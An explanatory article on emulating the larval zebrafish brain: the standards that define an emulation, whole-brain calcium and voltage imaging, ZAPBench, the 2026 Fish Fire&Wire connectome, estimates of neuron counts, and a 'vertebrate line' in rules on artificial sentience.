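# Larval zebrafish brain emulation and the vertebrate line in rules on artificial sentience

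## What is a brain emulation, and why might a larval zebrafish be the first vertebrate one?

A brain emulation is a computer model that does what a brain does by reproducing the processes inside it. Nobody has yet built a fully faithful one for any animal. The idea began largely as speculation about copying human minds, but practical work today focuses on a millimetre-long worm, the fruit fly, and the young of the zebrafish (*Danio rerio*), a small freshwater fish common in biology laboratories. Only the zebrafish is a vertebrate, an animal with a backbone. Many people attribute feeling most readily to vertebrates, so the zebrafish raises more sharply than the worm or the fly the questions of whether a sufficiently good model of its brain could suffer and whether the law should forbid building one.

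Brains work mainly through neurons, cells that carry electrical signals. A typical vertebrate neuron collects input from other neurons and fires a brief pulse, or spike, when that input pushes its voltage past a threshold. The spike travels along a thin fibre to the cell's synapses, which are junctions a few hundred nanometres wide. There the neuron releases chemicals across a gap of 20 to 30 nanometres, making the next cell more or less likely to fire. Other chemicals, called neuromodulators, such as dopamine, act over a wider area and change how whole groups of neurons respond. A connectome is a map of all the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them.

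### From a living brain to a running model

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a broad survey of the field, divides brain emulation into three steps. Researchers first record the brain activity of a living animal, most often by calcium imaging, in which they breed animals whose neurons make a protein that glows when calcium enters a firing cell, and film the glow through a microscope. They then kill the animal, preserve its brain chemically, cut the brain into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph the slices with an electron microscope. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes, which is called proofreading. Finally, modellers turn the resulting map of neurons and synapses into a running program, with one or more equations for every neuron and a connection for every synapse.

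The equations can be simple. In the leaky integrate-and-fire model, each neuron is a single point whose voltage V follows

τ dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + R·I

where I is the incoming current, R the cell's resistance, V_rest its resting voltage and τ the time it takes for a disturbance to fade. Input raises the voltage, the voltage leaks back towards rest, and if it reaches the threshold first the model registers a spike and resets. More detailed models divide the neuron into compartments and track the channels in its membrane. The detail is expensive: according to Schons, in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, a single neuron can easily have 50,000 free parameters.

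A wiring map alone leaves most of those parameters open, because it shows which cells touch but little about how strongly a synapse acts or how readily a cell fires. Recordings of neural activity help to fill the gap. Modellers can also hold back part of a recording and check whether the model predicts it, or give the model a virtual body, feed it sensory input and compare its movements with the animal's. But Zanichelli and colleagues point out that passive observation often cannot single out one set of parameters, because quite different settings can fit the same data. They therefore want experiments that switch chosen neurons on or off and measure what happens to the rest.

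### Simulation and emulation

Zanichelli and colleagues follow a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom in distinguishing "simulation" from "emulation", words people often use interchangeably. A *simulation*, given the same inputs and starting conditions, matches a system's outputs without necessarily reproducing their internal causes. An *emulation* matches the outputs by implementing the same internal causal dynamics, at a chosen level of biophysical detail. For example, a model can emulate a brain at the level of spiking cells while ignoring individual molecules. Whether that level is detailed enough is a separate dispute.

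Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will probably invent one, because a diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. An emulation of that brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

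In March 2026, the startup Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fruit fly that walked towards food, stopped to groom itself and then ate. Posts on social media called it an uploaded fly. The brain model behind it, which Philip Shiu and colleagues had published in 2024, had about 140,000 integrate-and-fire neurons and roughly 50 million connections taken from a real fly's connectome. But as Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains, the company used only a few of the neurons that carry commands out of the brain to direct the body. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, produced the leg movements. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* objected that a body this competent can turn almost any signal, even random noise, into fly-like behaviour.

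An experiment published that August supports the objection. *The digital sphinx* (Tuthill, 2026) describes how a University of Washington team connected a worm's connectome to a simulated fly body and trained an artificial network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The simulated body walked very much like a real fly, though a worm has no legs and its wiring contains nothing about walking. Lifelike behaviour is therefore weak evidence of emulation. Comparing activity inside the model with activity inside the animal, cell by cell, provides better evidence, and the zebrafish larva is a much better subject for that comparison than the fly.

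How much must a model get right before it counts? Zanichelli and colleagues propose a floor, the *minimal brain emulation*. The report's web edition, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), sets out what such a model must do:

- include approximately all the brain's neurons;
- follow an accurate connectome at the level of synapses;
- represent the diversity of cell types;
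- use at least point neurons, such as the integrate-and-fire kind;
- run at the timescale of spikes.

Passing makes a model a candidate and no more. How faithfully it matches the animal is a further, quantitative question.

This minimum standard is low, since it does not require neuromodulators, learning or a body. The fly model of Shiu and colleagues already comes close to meeting it. That model falls short mainly on cell types, because its neurons differ little except in their wiring and whether they excite or inhibit their targets. Schons, who led the report, uses a much stricter working definition of a "biologically faithful" emulation, which also requires non-neural cells, neurons with several compartments, connections that grow and disappear, interacting neuromodulators and a virtual body. No existing model of any animal meets it. If a law used the word "emulation" without saying which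 standard it meant, the first model to qualify under the looser standard would appear many years before the first to qualify under the stricter one.

"Whole brain" also needs a numerical threshold, because researchers have applied the phrase to quite partial models and recordings. The 2025 report counts a model as whole-brain if it includes at least 90% of the animal's neurons. The web edition requires 95% of neurons across 95% of the brain's volume. In a brain of 100,000 neurons, a model could omit 10,000 under the first rule and 5,000 under the second. The volume condition also rules out models that omit one large region.

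### The ladder of species

Surveys of the field usually arrange their animals in the order worm, fly, fish, mouse, human. The table combines neuron counts and volumes from Zanichelli and colleagues with Schons's figures for the share of neurons covered by the best single-cell recordings.

| Animal | Neurons | Brain volume | Share of neurons recorded | Wiring map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*), adult | about 300 | 0.002 mm³ (whole animal) | about 50% | complete |
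| Fruit fly, adult | about 140,000 | 0.04 mm³ | about 1% | complete |
| Zebrafish, larva | about 100,000 or somewhat more | 0.08 mm³ | 70–80% | whole brain, proofreading unfinished |
| Mouse, adult | about 70 million | 420–460 mm³ | 1–2% | about 1 mm³ of cortex |
| Human, adult | about 86 billion | 1–1.5 million mm³ | close to 0% | about 1 mm³ of cortex |

A larval zebrafish has about as many neurons as an adult fly, and may well have fewer, so size does not explain the fish's place above the fly. The FlyWire consortium proofread 139,255 neurons in its map of an adult female fly. Estimates for the larva range from about 100,000 neurons to about 140,000, the figure given by Janelia's *Fish Fire&Wire*, a project to map one.

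The larva differs from the worm in its ancestry and in the layout of its brain. It has the basic plan of a vertebrate brain, and its neurons signal with spikes as a mammal's do, whereas only a few of the worm's neurons seem to spike. He, Morra and Naumann (2025), discussing whole-brain recordings by Légaré and colleagues, report that key features of how mammalian brain networks are organised also appear in the larva. This similarity in patterns of activity across regions gives neuroscientists a reason to expect that what they learn from the fish will also apply to mammals, but it does not show what, if anything, the fish feels.

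### Why the larva, and not the adult or the mouse

Researchers mostly study the larva at five to seven days post fertilization (dpf). At that age it is a few millimetres long, and its brain, excluding the spinal cord, measures roughly 0.4 by 0.8 by 0.25 millimetres. The larva is also transparent, so researchers can see neurons deep in the brain with a microscope without opening the skull. In ordinary fish, pigment blocks the view after the first week or two, but strains without pigment stay clear for longer.

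Skin breathing is almost as useful. Until about day 15 the larva takes in oxygen through its skin, so an experimenter can hold its head still in agarose, a clear gel, without anaesthetising or paralysing it. With the gel cut away from its tail, the larva can "swim" through a projected scene that moves in response to its tail beats. It can also go for long periods without food, so long recordings need little upkeep.

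A model of the larva would have a fair amount of behaviour to reproduce. From the third or fourth day, the larva makes slow forward swims, escapes from sudden sounds or touches by bending into a C and darting away, and lines itself up with prey using a tail movement called the J-turn. When the visual scene drifts, it swims to hold its position. It also learns in simple ways. By day five it habituates, responding less and less to a repeated stimulus, and the longest-lasting form of habituation requires making new proteins. Larvae can also learn to move their tails at a light signal and to avoid places where they have received electric shocks. Shoaling begins around day nine or ten, after the age at which researchers make most whole-brain recordings.

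Zanichelli and colleagues list several drawbacks of the larva. Memory and individuality are limited at five or six days. The brain also grows so fast that it can change substantially within hours, which makes it risky to combine the wiring of one fish with the activity of another. Janelia, a research campus in the United States, and groups at Harvard and Google have now recorded brain activity and mapped wiring in the same six-day-old larva. This is probably the most important advance of 2026 because it avoids that risk, and no other vertebrate has a comparable dataset.

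The adult zebrafish lacks most of these advantages. It has around 10 million neurons, a hundred times as many as the larva. Its brain is about 4.5 millimetres long and, in ordinary strains, no longer transparent. Mice are even harder to emulate. Schons puts the cost of reconstructing a neuron at about $100 in animals with fewer than a million neurons and more than $1,000 in mice, where proofreading one complex cell can take 40 hours or more. At those prices, a larva's map would cost around $10 million and a mouse's more than $70 billion. Better tracing software is making mapping cheaper, but it doesn't improve recording. On current trends, Schons expects robust whole-brain recording in mice late this century, if ever.

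Forecasts for the small animals are much shorter. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, published in May 2026, estimates three to eight years for full emulations of the zebrafish and the fly. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that Eon Systems plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years, which would make a mammal the first emulated vertebrate. Eon could plausibly build some sort of mouse-sized model in that time, but not an emulation even in the minimal sense, because that needs an accurate whole-brain connectome. The largest dense map of mouse brain covers about one cubic millimetre out of more than 400.

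### Nociception, pain and sentience

Whether a model of the larva could suffer is a separate question from whether it meets an engineering standard, and three terms help keep the issues apart. *Nociception* is the nervous system's detection of harmful stimuli. It can happen without any feeling, as when a person's hand jerks back from a hot pan before the burn starts to hurt. *Pain* is the unpleasant experience that may accompany nociception. *Sentience* is the broader capacity for any experience that feels good or bad, including fear, hunger and pleasure. Whatever feels pain is sentient, but a creature could be sentient and never feel pain, and nociception alone doesn't prove either. Zebrafish larvae have nociception, and neuroscientists have found neurons that help drive their escape from harmful stimuli. Reproducing that circuit and the resulting escape in a model would not settle whether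 the fish or the model feels anything.

A *vertebrate line* is a cut-off in a rule that restricts work on vertebrates, or on models of their brains, but allows the same work on other animals. If a rule against artificial sentience used one, it would allow emulations of the worm and the fly, regardless of quality. The restriction would first apply to the larval zebrafish, probably decades before anyone has the data to emulate a mouse.

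## How is activity recorded across a whole larval brain?

Researchers record the larva's brain by filming neurons that glow when they fire. They first used this kind of imaging in a living vertebrate in the zebrafish's spinal cord, with a synthetic dye (Böhm, Wang and Kawashima, *Voltage imaging in zebrafish using high-speed light-sheet microscopy*, 2026). In March 2013, Misha Ahrens, Philipp Keller and colleagues extended it to nearly every neuron in the larval brain (Cossins, *Fish Brain on Film*). A later dataset, *Whole-brain light-sheet imaging data* (Chen, Mu and colleagues, 2018), covers 18 larvae, with about 100,000 neurons in each.

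Speed has been harder to improve than coverage. Conventional whole-brain calcium imaging makes 0.8 to 3 complete scans a second, according to *Voltage imaging of neurons distributed across entire brains of larval zebrafish* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The recording most modellers now use was made at about one scan a second. Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues (2025) released it in *ZAPBENCH* as the basis of a contest to predict the fish's brain activity half a minute ahead. It comes from a single fish six days after fertilisation and illustrates how a spike becomes a data point.

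### From a spike to a number

When a neuron spikes, channels in its membrane open and calcium flows in. The fish in the ZAPBench recording carried a gene for GCaMP, a protein that glows green under blue light when it binds calcium. The glow lasts much longer than the spike. Lueckmann and colleagues slowed it further by using a version of GCaMP that collects in the cell's nucleus, where calcium levels change more gradually. Their microscope imaged each cell only about once a second, and a slower glow was more likely to still be visible at the next scan.

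The microscope lit the brain one thin slice at a time. A laser beam swept sideways fast enough to form a sheet, a camera above the fish photographed the lit plane, and the setup moved up four micrometres for the next picture. Each volume, or frame, consisted of 72 planes and took 914 milliseconds to record. One laser entered from the left side of the head and a second from the front, between the eyes. The left laser switched off whenever it would have crossed an eye, so the fish wouldn't see it.

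Over two hours the brain shifted and changed shape, so cells moved from their starting positions. The team took a sharper reference scan at the start and used it to correct every later frame. Software first roughly aligned each frame, then estimated how far each small patch of tissue had moved and warped the image to undo the movement. It treated the brain as a mesh of springs so that neighbouring patches stayed together. Small errors probably remain. The brain was still growing, and the team saw a few cells being born or migrating during the session.

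Next, the team trained a neural network to find the cells, using 2,176 neurons that people had outlined by hand. It marked 82,536 candidate cells in the whole scan. After the team removed tiny fragments, cells in image layers with artefacts and 113 objects outside the brain, 71,721 remained. Nobody corrected the network's outlines by hand. In eight test regions the network found 1,450 cells, fairly close to the 1,358 that people had counted, but in the worst region it found only 131 of 214. Some of the dataset's "neurons" are therefore two or more cells merged, and others are pieces of one cell.

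The last step averages the brightness inside each outline and compares it with that cell's own baseline:

ΔF/F = (F − F₀) / F₀

Here F is a cell's brightness in a given frame, and F₀ is its baseline, the 8th percentile of its brightness over the surrounding six minutes. If the baseline is 100 and the brightness rises to 130, the data point is 0.3. The series of these values for one cell is its activity trace. The procedure does not convert the values into spike counts.

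### Swimming without moving

A larva held by the head can "swim" through a projected scene without even moving its tail. In their main text Lueckmann and colleagues describe a fish that could move its tail, but their methods section describes one that they had paralysed with α-bungarotoxin, a toxin that blocks the signal from nerve to muscle. The brain of a paralysed fish still sends commands to swim. Two glass pipettes, attached to the tail by gentle suction, picked up these commands from the motor nerves, and a computer used their strength to move stripes projected beneath the fish:

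stripe velocity = drift speed − gain × swim power

If the fish did nothing, the stripes drifted forward, as the riverbed seems to do when a current carries a fish backwards. If it tried to swim, they slid back. Neuroscientists call these attempts, made by nerve signals alone, *fictive swimming*. Larvae swim less vigorously when a higher gain makes each attempt carry them further.

The fish went through nine conditions in about two hours.

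| Condition | What the fish saw | Behaviour under study |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | drifting stripes, with weak and strong feedback alternating every 30 seconds | adjusting the strength of swimming |
| Dots | flickering dots that at times all moved right | gathering evidence before a decision |
| Flash | light and darkness, alternating every 30 seconds | startle |
| Taxis | left and right halves of the scene light or dark | steering by light |
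| Turning | stripes drifting forward, back, left or right | turning |
| Position | a one-second push, a pause, then steady drift | making up for lost ground |
| Open loop | 15 minutes of drift that ignored the fish's swimming | giving up when effort is futile |
| Rotation | stripes rotating one way, then the other | response to rotation |
| Dark | nothing | spontaneous activity |

The output is a table of 7,879 frames by 71,721 neurons, or about 565 million numbers. The fish was shown visual stimuli but no prey, and it wasn't exposed to touch, heat or chemical irritants, so the recording offers no direct evidence on how the brain responds to harm. Because the fish was paralysed, it also got no signals from its tail bending or from water flowing past its skin. A model fitted to this recording alone would reflect that unusual state. Lueckmann and colleagues also expect models trained on it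 to predict other larvae less well, because brains differ from fish to fish.

Estimates of how many neurons the larva has differ, so the share of the brain recorded is unsettled. The 71,721 cells are 92% of the 78,000 neurons that Wang and colleagues assume for a seven-day-old fish, 72% of the usual round figure of 100,000, and 51% of the roughly 140,000 in Janelia's wiring map of a six-day-old larva. Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that no recording of any animal yet passes their 90% threshold, but this one would pass on the lowest count and fail on the other two. Some cells were missing because the microscope could not image all the way to the underside of the brain.

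### What a slow film loses

A neuron firing steadily 40 times a second fires about 37 times (40 × 0.914) in one 914-millisecond frame, and the dataset has one number for all of those spikes. The microscope has to image 72 planes per frame, so it can spend at most about 13 milliseconds on each, during which this neuron fires at most once. Nearly all the spikes are therefore detected only through the glow they leave behind. If the neuron had fired all 37 spikes in the first half of the frame and then gone quiet, the number might have been somewhat different, but nobody could recover the firing pattern from it.

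This treatment preserves slow changes in activity reasonably well but loses the order in which neurons fire, which a modeller needs to work out which cells drive which. Böhm and colleagues describe an experiment that filmed about a dozen midbrain neurons fast enough to capture single spikes while a larva swam fictively. Some cells fired for 20 to 30 milliseconds as a swim began and then fell silent. Others fired throughout the swim but lagged behind the signal in the tail. The first group may carry the command to swim, and the second a copy of that command sent to the rest of the brain. In the ZAPBench recording, both groups could light up in the same frame, so the command and its copy would look alike.

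Even Zanichelli and colleagues' minimal standard for emulation requires a model to run at the timescale of spikes. A larval model could meet that requirement and produce precise spike times for every cell, but the best whole-brain calcium recording could not show whether those times were right.

### Filming voltage directly

Voltage imaging avoids the delay by measuring voltage instead of calcium. Researchers give the fish an indicator protein that sits in the outer membrane of its neurons and changes brightness with the voltage across the membrane. Such proteins can follow a spike within a millisecond or so, but it is hard to collect enough light in so short a time.

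A camera that collects N photons from a cell measures its brightness with an unavoidable relative error of about 1/√N, so 10,000 photons give an error of 1%. A larval neuron is about five micrometres across, half the width of a large neuron in a mammal's cortex, and Böhm and colleagues estimate that it yields two to four times less light. The signal is also weaker than in calcium imaging, where changes in brightness often exceed 50%. With the indicator Wang and colleagues used, a spike changed a cell's brightness by about 10%. Because the glow comes from the membrane, tightly packed neighbours are hard to tell apart. Stronger laser light reduces the relative error but bleaches the indicator.

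The microscope Wang and colleagues published in August 2026 is the largest advance so far. Moving a heavy lens up and down hundreds of times a second is impractical, so they shifted the focus with a mirror weighing about a hundredth of a gram. They split the image between two fast cameras. The system scanned each 30-plane volume in 4.98 milliseconds, or 200.8 volumes a second, more than 180 times the ZAPBench rate.

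The team filmed eight paralysed larvae, five to six days old, but excluded one with a slow heartbeat and three that had drifted too far between trials. They found 17,419 to 25,552 probable neurons in each of the remaining four. Passing blood cells bent the sheet of light and cast moving stripes across the brain, which made cells flicker as though they were spiking. This problem is common in light-sheet imaging of zebrafish. After the team discarded the affected cells, each fish had 12,935 to 19,039 left, which they estimated was at most about a quarter of the brain. According to Trafton's *High-speed microscopy reveals electrical activity across the brain*, they had hoped to get the indicator into every neuron.

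Even at this speed, the method misses spikes. The team filmed a single plane 1,000 times a second, then counted the spikes again using only every fifth image. Among 201 neurons, this lost 30% of the spikes. If that rate holds elsewhere, the best of the four recordings caught about 0.24 × 0.7 ≈ 17% of the brain's spikes. A slower indicator would help because each spike's signal would last until the next scan. In simulations, a slower indicator called ASAP5-Kv preserved 99.7% of spikes, but protein engineers have yet to combine its timing with the brightness of the indicator used here.

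Most trials lasted about 35 seconds. The laser was about 33 times as powerful as in calcium imaging, and the indicator lost half its brightness in three and a half minutes, although one 200-second recording still showed clear spikes at the end. The team found no significant tissue damage in the exposed fish. They did not measure fictive swimming, so they could not match some bursts of hindbrain activity, possibly connected with swimming, to behaviour.

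After an ultraviolet light came on, Wang and colleagues saw neurons in the optic tectum, the part of the midbrain that receives input from the eyes, fire in a rough wave from the outer side towards the middle. The wave lasted about 200 milliseconds, less than a quarter of one ZAPBench frame. The order of firing was only loosely consistent between trials. In two of the fish, the delay before a neuron's peak in one trial correlated with its delay in the next at only 0.21 and 0.28. Cho, Eom and colleagues (2026) have also filmed voltage in three dimensions, in *Three-dimensional voltage imaging in live larval zebrafish brains*. Their indicator is entirely genetically encoded, while the one Wang and colleagues used needs an added dye.

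### Adding the genes

A trace shows when a neuron was active but not what kind of neuron it is. Two cells with similar traces may release different chemicals and affect their neighbours in opposite ways. *Whole-Brain Co-Mapping of Gene Expression and Neuronal Activity at Cellular Resolution* (Legorreta, Fleishman and Hesselink, 2026) introduced WARP, a method that supplies some of the missing information by measuring which genes each recorded cell is using.

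The experiment begins in the familiar way, with calcium imaging of a paralysed larva during fictive swimming, at two volumes a second. As the blog post *Reading the brain* explains, the researchers then preserve the fish and embed its brain in a gel that swells to twice the original size, which makes the crowded cells easier to separate. Over fourteen rounds of staining, fluorescent probes attach to the RNA copies of particular genes, showing where each gene is active. The swelling and handling distort the tissue, so software has to match each stained cell to the same cell in the calcium recording, and it succeeds for roughly 80% of them. Three fish yielded more than 238,000 neurons with both an activity trace and readings for up to 41 genes.

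Legorreta and colleagues sorted these cells into more than 2,000 groups by gene expression, location and response. They also found that, for most of the genes they tested, neurons expressing the same gene had more similar activity. *Reading the brain* reports that the comparison was with nearby neurons that didn't express the gene, which makes proximity alone a less likely explanation. This is useful to modellers because a minimal emulation has to represent different cell types, which a film of glowing nuclei doesn't identify. Still, 41 genes is a small sample of the roughly 20,000 in a vertebrate genome, and a gene's activity is only weak evidence of how strongly a given synapse acts.

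### What no method yet records

No one has recorded every spike from every neuron in a larval brain. Recording more neurons usually means sampling each one less often, because a camera can read only so many pixels a second and a living brain can tolerate only so much light. Lueckmann and colleagues gave up speed for coverage and recorded for two hours, a length limited by light damage to the tissue. Wang and colleagues favored speed over coverage and recorded for seconds to minutes. Faster cameras and better indicators should improve both coverage and speed, and nothing in either experiment suggests a fixed barrier in a brain this size.

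Recording a freely swimming larva is a further problem. Light-field microscopes capture a whole volume in one exposure, which is fast enough to follow a larva as it swims, and researchers have used them on freely moving fish since at least 2017. But Wang and colleagues report that when such a microscope takes in the full depth of the brain, its resolution falls to about three micrometres, too coarse to separate tightly packed cells. Wang, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *The geometry and dimensionality of brain-wide activity*, did record whole-brain calcium activity during hunting, but modellers still lack a recording that follows nearly every cell individually while the fish hunts freely.

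*CaMPARI2 enables stimulus-locked whole-brain activity mapping at cellular resolution* (Robbins, Bredbenner and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial solution to this that works in unrestrained larvae. The indicator changes colour when calcium is high and violet light is on, so cells active at a chosen moment stay marked for later imaging. The result is a snapshot, which suits a sudden event such as an escape better than a long pursuit.

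Chemical signals are the least completely recorded part of brain activity. Sensors exist for some neuromodulators, but Zanichelli and colleagues note that they cover only a small fraction of the hundreds in these animals. Results from the existing sensors show how much calcium imaging can miss. Böhm and colleagues describe a study of the neurons that release serotonin, in which researchers filmed voltage and used separate sensors for serotonin and two other signalling chemicals, glutamate and GABA. Each attempt to swim first silenced the serotonin neurons. They then rebounded, more strongly if the scene had moved as the fish's effort should have made it move, and serotonin built up over repeated successful swims. Destroying nearby GABA-releasing neurons weakened both the silencing and the rebound. The ZAPBench recording includes no direct measurements of any of these chemicals. Serotonin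 also plays a part in mood and wakefulness, so the missing signals may matter even more to a study of what the fish feels, if it feels anything, than to a model of how it swims.

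## How complete is the wiring diagram of the larval brain?

The 2026 wiring diagram of a six-day-old larva covers the whole brain, but people are still correcting it. Earlier maps of other larvae either missed the thinnest fibres or left most of them in pieces. Even a fully corrected map would omit some things a modeller needs.

### From a fish to a map

A neuron sends signals down a long fibre, the axon, and receives them on branching fibres called dendrites. In the larva these fibres can be as thin as 50 nanometres, according to *Automated synapse-level reconstruction of neural circuits in the larval zebrafish brain* (Svara, Förster and colleagues, 2022). The vesicles that store a synapse's chemicals are about 40 nanometres wide. A light microscope blurs such small details together. The review *Studying zebrafish nervous system structure and function in health and disease* calls electron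 microscopy the only method that reliably reveals synaptic connections.

The fish must first be preserved. In *Whole-brain serial-section electron microscopy in larval zebrafish*, Hildebrand, Cicconet and colleagues (2017) found that too little fixative reached the brain when the larva's skin was intact. They therefore anaesthetised a larva, checked that its blood was still flowing and opened the skin over the brain with a sharpened tungsten needle, which took a minute or two. They then fixed the tissue with formaldehyde and glutaraldehyde, stained it with osmium and uranium compounds, replaced the water with resin and baked the block until it was hard enough to slice.

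Petkova, Januszewski and colleagues, in *A connectomic resource for neural cataloguing and circuit dissection* (2025), describe how they cut up a later fish, Fish1. An automated knife took four and a half days to cut 17,500 slices, each 30 nanometres thick, and laid them on 110 metres of tape. A microscope with 61 electron beams photographed the slices that held the brain, producing 370 terabytes of images. The knife sometimes skipped, leaving 387 slices of double thickness, but the team never lost three in a row. Across a long gap, a thin axon can shift so far that nobody can tell which one it was. Svara and colleagues instead kept the block inside the microscope, photographed its face, shaved off 25 nanometres and repeated this almost 29,000 times over 66 days.

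Next, software traces the cells. A flood-filling network starts at one point inside a cell and works outwards, predicting which neighbouring points belong to the same cell. It can mistakenly split one neuron into pieces or merge two neurons into one. Svara and colleagues tuned their network to avoid merges, because splits are easier for people to repair. In a sample of 18 neurons, proofreaders needed an average of 98.5 mouse clicks per cell to fix splits and 2.8 to fix merges. For eight cells that people had also traced by hand, proofreading the software's output took about 1.1 hours per cell, compared with 58 hours for manual tracing with repeated checks.

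Other networks detect synapses, which usually show a cloud of vesicles on the sending side, a narrow cleft, and a darkened membrane on the receiving side. In four test regions, 88–96% of the clefts that Svara and colleagues' software marked were real, and the software found 93–98% of the clefts that people had marked. To enter a synapse in a wiring diagram, the software or a proofreader must also trace the axon back to one cell body and the dendrite back to another.

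### The maps so far

Hildebrand and colleagues imaged the first whole brain, from a larva at 5.5 dpf. Each image point covered 18.8 by 18.8 nanometres in a slice about 60 nanometres thick, so each slice was thicker than the finest fibres. The team re-imaged chosen areas at 4 nanometres per pixel, but across the whole brain they could follow only axons with myelin, a fatty sheath that makes them thick and easy to see. They reconstructed 2,589 stretches of these axons and followed 834 of them to a cell body. The total length, including some attached dendrites, was about 40 centimetres. Petkova and colleagues' figures for Fish1 imply roughly 250 metres of neural fibre in a slightly older brain, so the 2017 reconstruction probably covered well under 1% of the brain's fibre.

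Svara and colleagues imaged a fish five days after fertilisation. Their image points measured 14 by 14 by 25 nanometres, fine enough to trace thin fibres and recognise chemical synapses throughout the brain, though they left out the retinas. They had also recorded neurons that respond to visual motion in the same fish. They traced 208 of these neurons and found 1,079 synapses among them. They also mapped all 407 synaptic partners of two other neurons in the optic tectum. They left the software's tracing of the rest of the brain largely uncorrected.

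Fish1, at 7 dpf, has much sharper images, with each point covering 4 by 4 by 30 nanometres. Petkova and colleagues counted 187,053 cell bodies in the brain, spinal cord and nearby ganglia, which are clusters of neurons outside the brain. Software detected about 30 million synapses from axons to dendrites, of which roughly 15% are false, and 9.5 million more from one axon to another. But the software connected only about a fifth of the total fibre length to cell bodies, and most of that was dendrite. More than 7 million pieces of axon with at least one synapse had not been matched to a neuron.

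The loose axons are a serious gap. On average, the software traced the receiving side of just over 30% of a region's synapses to a cell body, but the sending side of fewer than 2%. If the two were independent, only about 0.6% of synapses (0.3 × 0.02), or fewer than 200,000 of the 30 million, would link two identified cells. Petkova and colleagues say that Fish1 is not a complete connectome and that its automatic version contains no fully reconstructed neuron.

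Researchers can still extract reliable local circuits from the wiring diagram. Petkova and colleagues had a theory of how the hindbrain controls which way the fish swims. In this theory, neurons on each side excite one another, which lets evidence about motion build up, and then inhibit the other side. Starting from four neurons, they traced partners by hand until they had a network of 915 cells, and its wiring fitted the theory. They proofread about 1,500 cells for this and two other studies, which took 10 minutes to an hour per cell.

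A related dataset from Harvard University, Fish1.5, covers part of the brain of another 7 dpf larva. It contains 62,745 cell bodies, and researchers had recorded the activity of 15,017 of them.

### Fish Fire&Wire

Fish Fire&Wire, the 2026 map from Janelia, Harvard and Google, extends the pairing of activity and wiring to a whole brain, with images as sharp as those of Fish1. It also includes sensory organs and motor nerve endings, so researchers can follow a signal from the skin or ear through the brain towards a muscle.

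Google Research's *Open datasets* describes the wiring diagram of the larval zebrafish brain as the first complete connectome for a vertebrate, with a draft finished in 2026. Janelia describes the work as not yet complete. The two descriptions are compatible if "complete" refers to how much of the brain the map covers and "draft" to how accurate it is. Software has traced cells and detected synapses throughout the brain, but people are still correcting the tracing, improving the synapse annotations and sorting the cells into types.

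Janelia estimates that the project will take about 35 proofreader-years. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is 70,000 hours, or half an hour for each of 140,000 neurons. This is within the range Petkova and colleagues report for Fish1, so the estimate is plausible for one careful pass. It probably doesn't allow enough time to check every branch several times. Janelia's project page gives no error rate for the draft.

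The data come out as numbered snapshots. Janelia planned a "relatively complete" one for the end of July 2026. Januszewski and Jain wrote in *A connectomics milestone* (September 2026) that their team had released a preliminary version and that a fully proofread map was still to come. No newer snapshot seems to have been announced. Laboratories can request access if they agree not to submit papers or preprints based on the data before December 1, 2027, and they must state which snapshot they used. Independent groups can examine the map now, but most of what they find, including any serious errors, may go unpublished for another year.

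A few early results have appeared as conference abstracts. One, *Recurrent networks across inter- and intra- regions*, seems to use the same data under the name Fish 2.03. It reports loops between the pallium (the upper part of the forebrain) and a deeper brain region. These loops might correspond to those between the thalamus and cortex in mammals.

The fish is almost certainly the one in the ZAPBench recording. Lueckmann and colleagues wrote in 2025 that cost had limited them to a single fish imaged by both methods, and that its electron microscope images were already being proofread. The age, the three institutions and the experiments also match. *Connectivity and dynamics across an entire vertebrate brain* (Chen, 2026) lists tasks from the ZAPBench session, including adjusting swimming strength and giving up after futile effort.

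Matching the activity images to the wiring images can also introduce errors. The brain changes shape during preservation and slicing, so software has to match each glowing nucleus to a cell body. In 2025 Lueckmann and colleagues had good matches for about 45,000 cells. Chen reports that both activity and wiring are now available for a majority of the brain's neurons. If the brain has 140,000 neurons, a majority is more than 70,000, so nearly all of the 71,721 recorded cells would need a match.

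| Map | Age | Size of image point (nm) | State of the wiring | Activity from the same fish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hildebrand and colleagues, 2017 | 5.5 dpf | 18.8 × 18.8 × 60 | myelinated axons only | none during tasks |
| Svara and colleagues, 2022 | 5 dpf | 14 × 14 × 25 | automatic tracing; several hundred cells proofread | 216 motion-sensitive neurons |
| Fish1, 2025 | 7 dpf | 4 × 4 × 30 | automatic tracing; about 1,500 cells proofread | none |
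| Fish Fire&Wire, 2026 | 6 dpf | 4 × 4 × 30 | whole-brain draft; proofreading under way | 71,721 cells |

### How many neurons does the larva have?

The usual figure for the larval brain is 100,000 neurons at 4–7 dpf, which *Methods for Mapping Neuronal Activity to Synaptic Connectivity* takes from earlier work. Electron microscope counts are very different, and much of the disagreement arises because studies count different things.

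Svara and colleagues found 121,956 probable nuclei, but that count includes glia, the brain's non-neural support cells, so the number of neurons must be lower. In the ZAPBench fish, Lueckmann and colleagues found about 190,000 cell bodies of all types. Janelia's figure of 140,000 neurons is about 74% of that total. At the same proportion, Svara and colleagues' fish would have about 90,000 neurons, close to the usual estimate.

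Petkova and colleagues report a minimum of 116,000 neurons in Fish1. They counted a cell as a neuron if the software had connected it to at least one synapse of the right kind, but the software often failed to trace the fibres leading to a cell body. Some of the remaining 71,000 cells are therefore also neurons, and the true total could easily be near 140,000.

Growth explains part of the difference between the 5 dpf fish and the older two, but probably not all of it. The 7 dpf fish had no more cell bodies than the 6 dpf fish, so a jump of more than 50% between days five and six would be surprising. The larger counts also cover more tissue. The Fish1 count includes spinal cord and ganglia, and the Fire&Wire images extend to peripheral structures.

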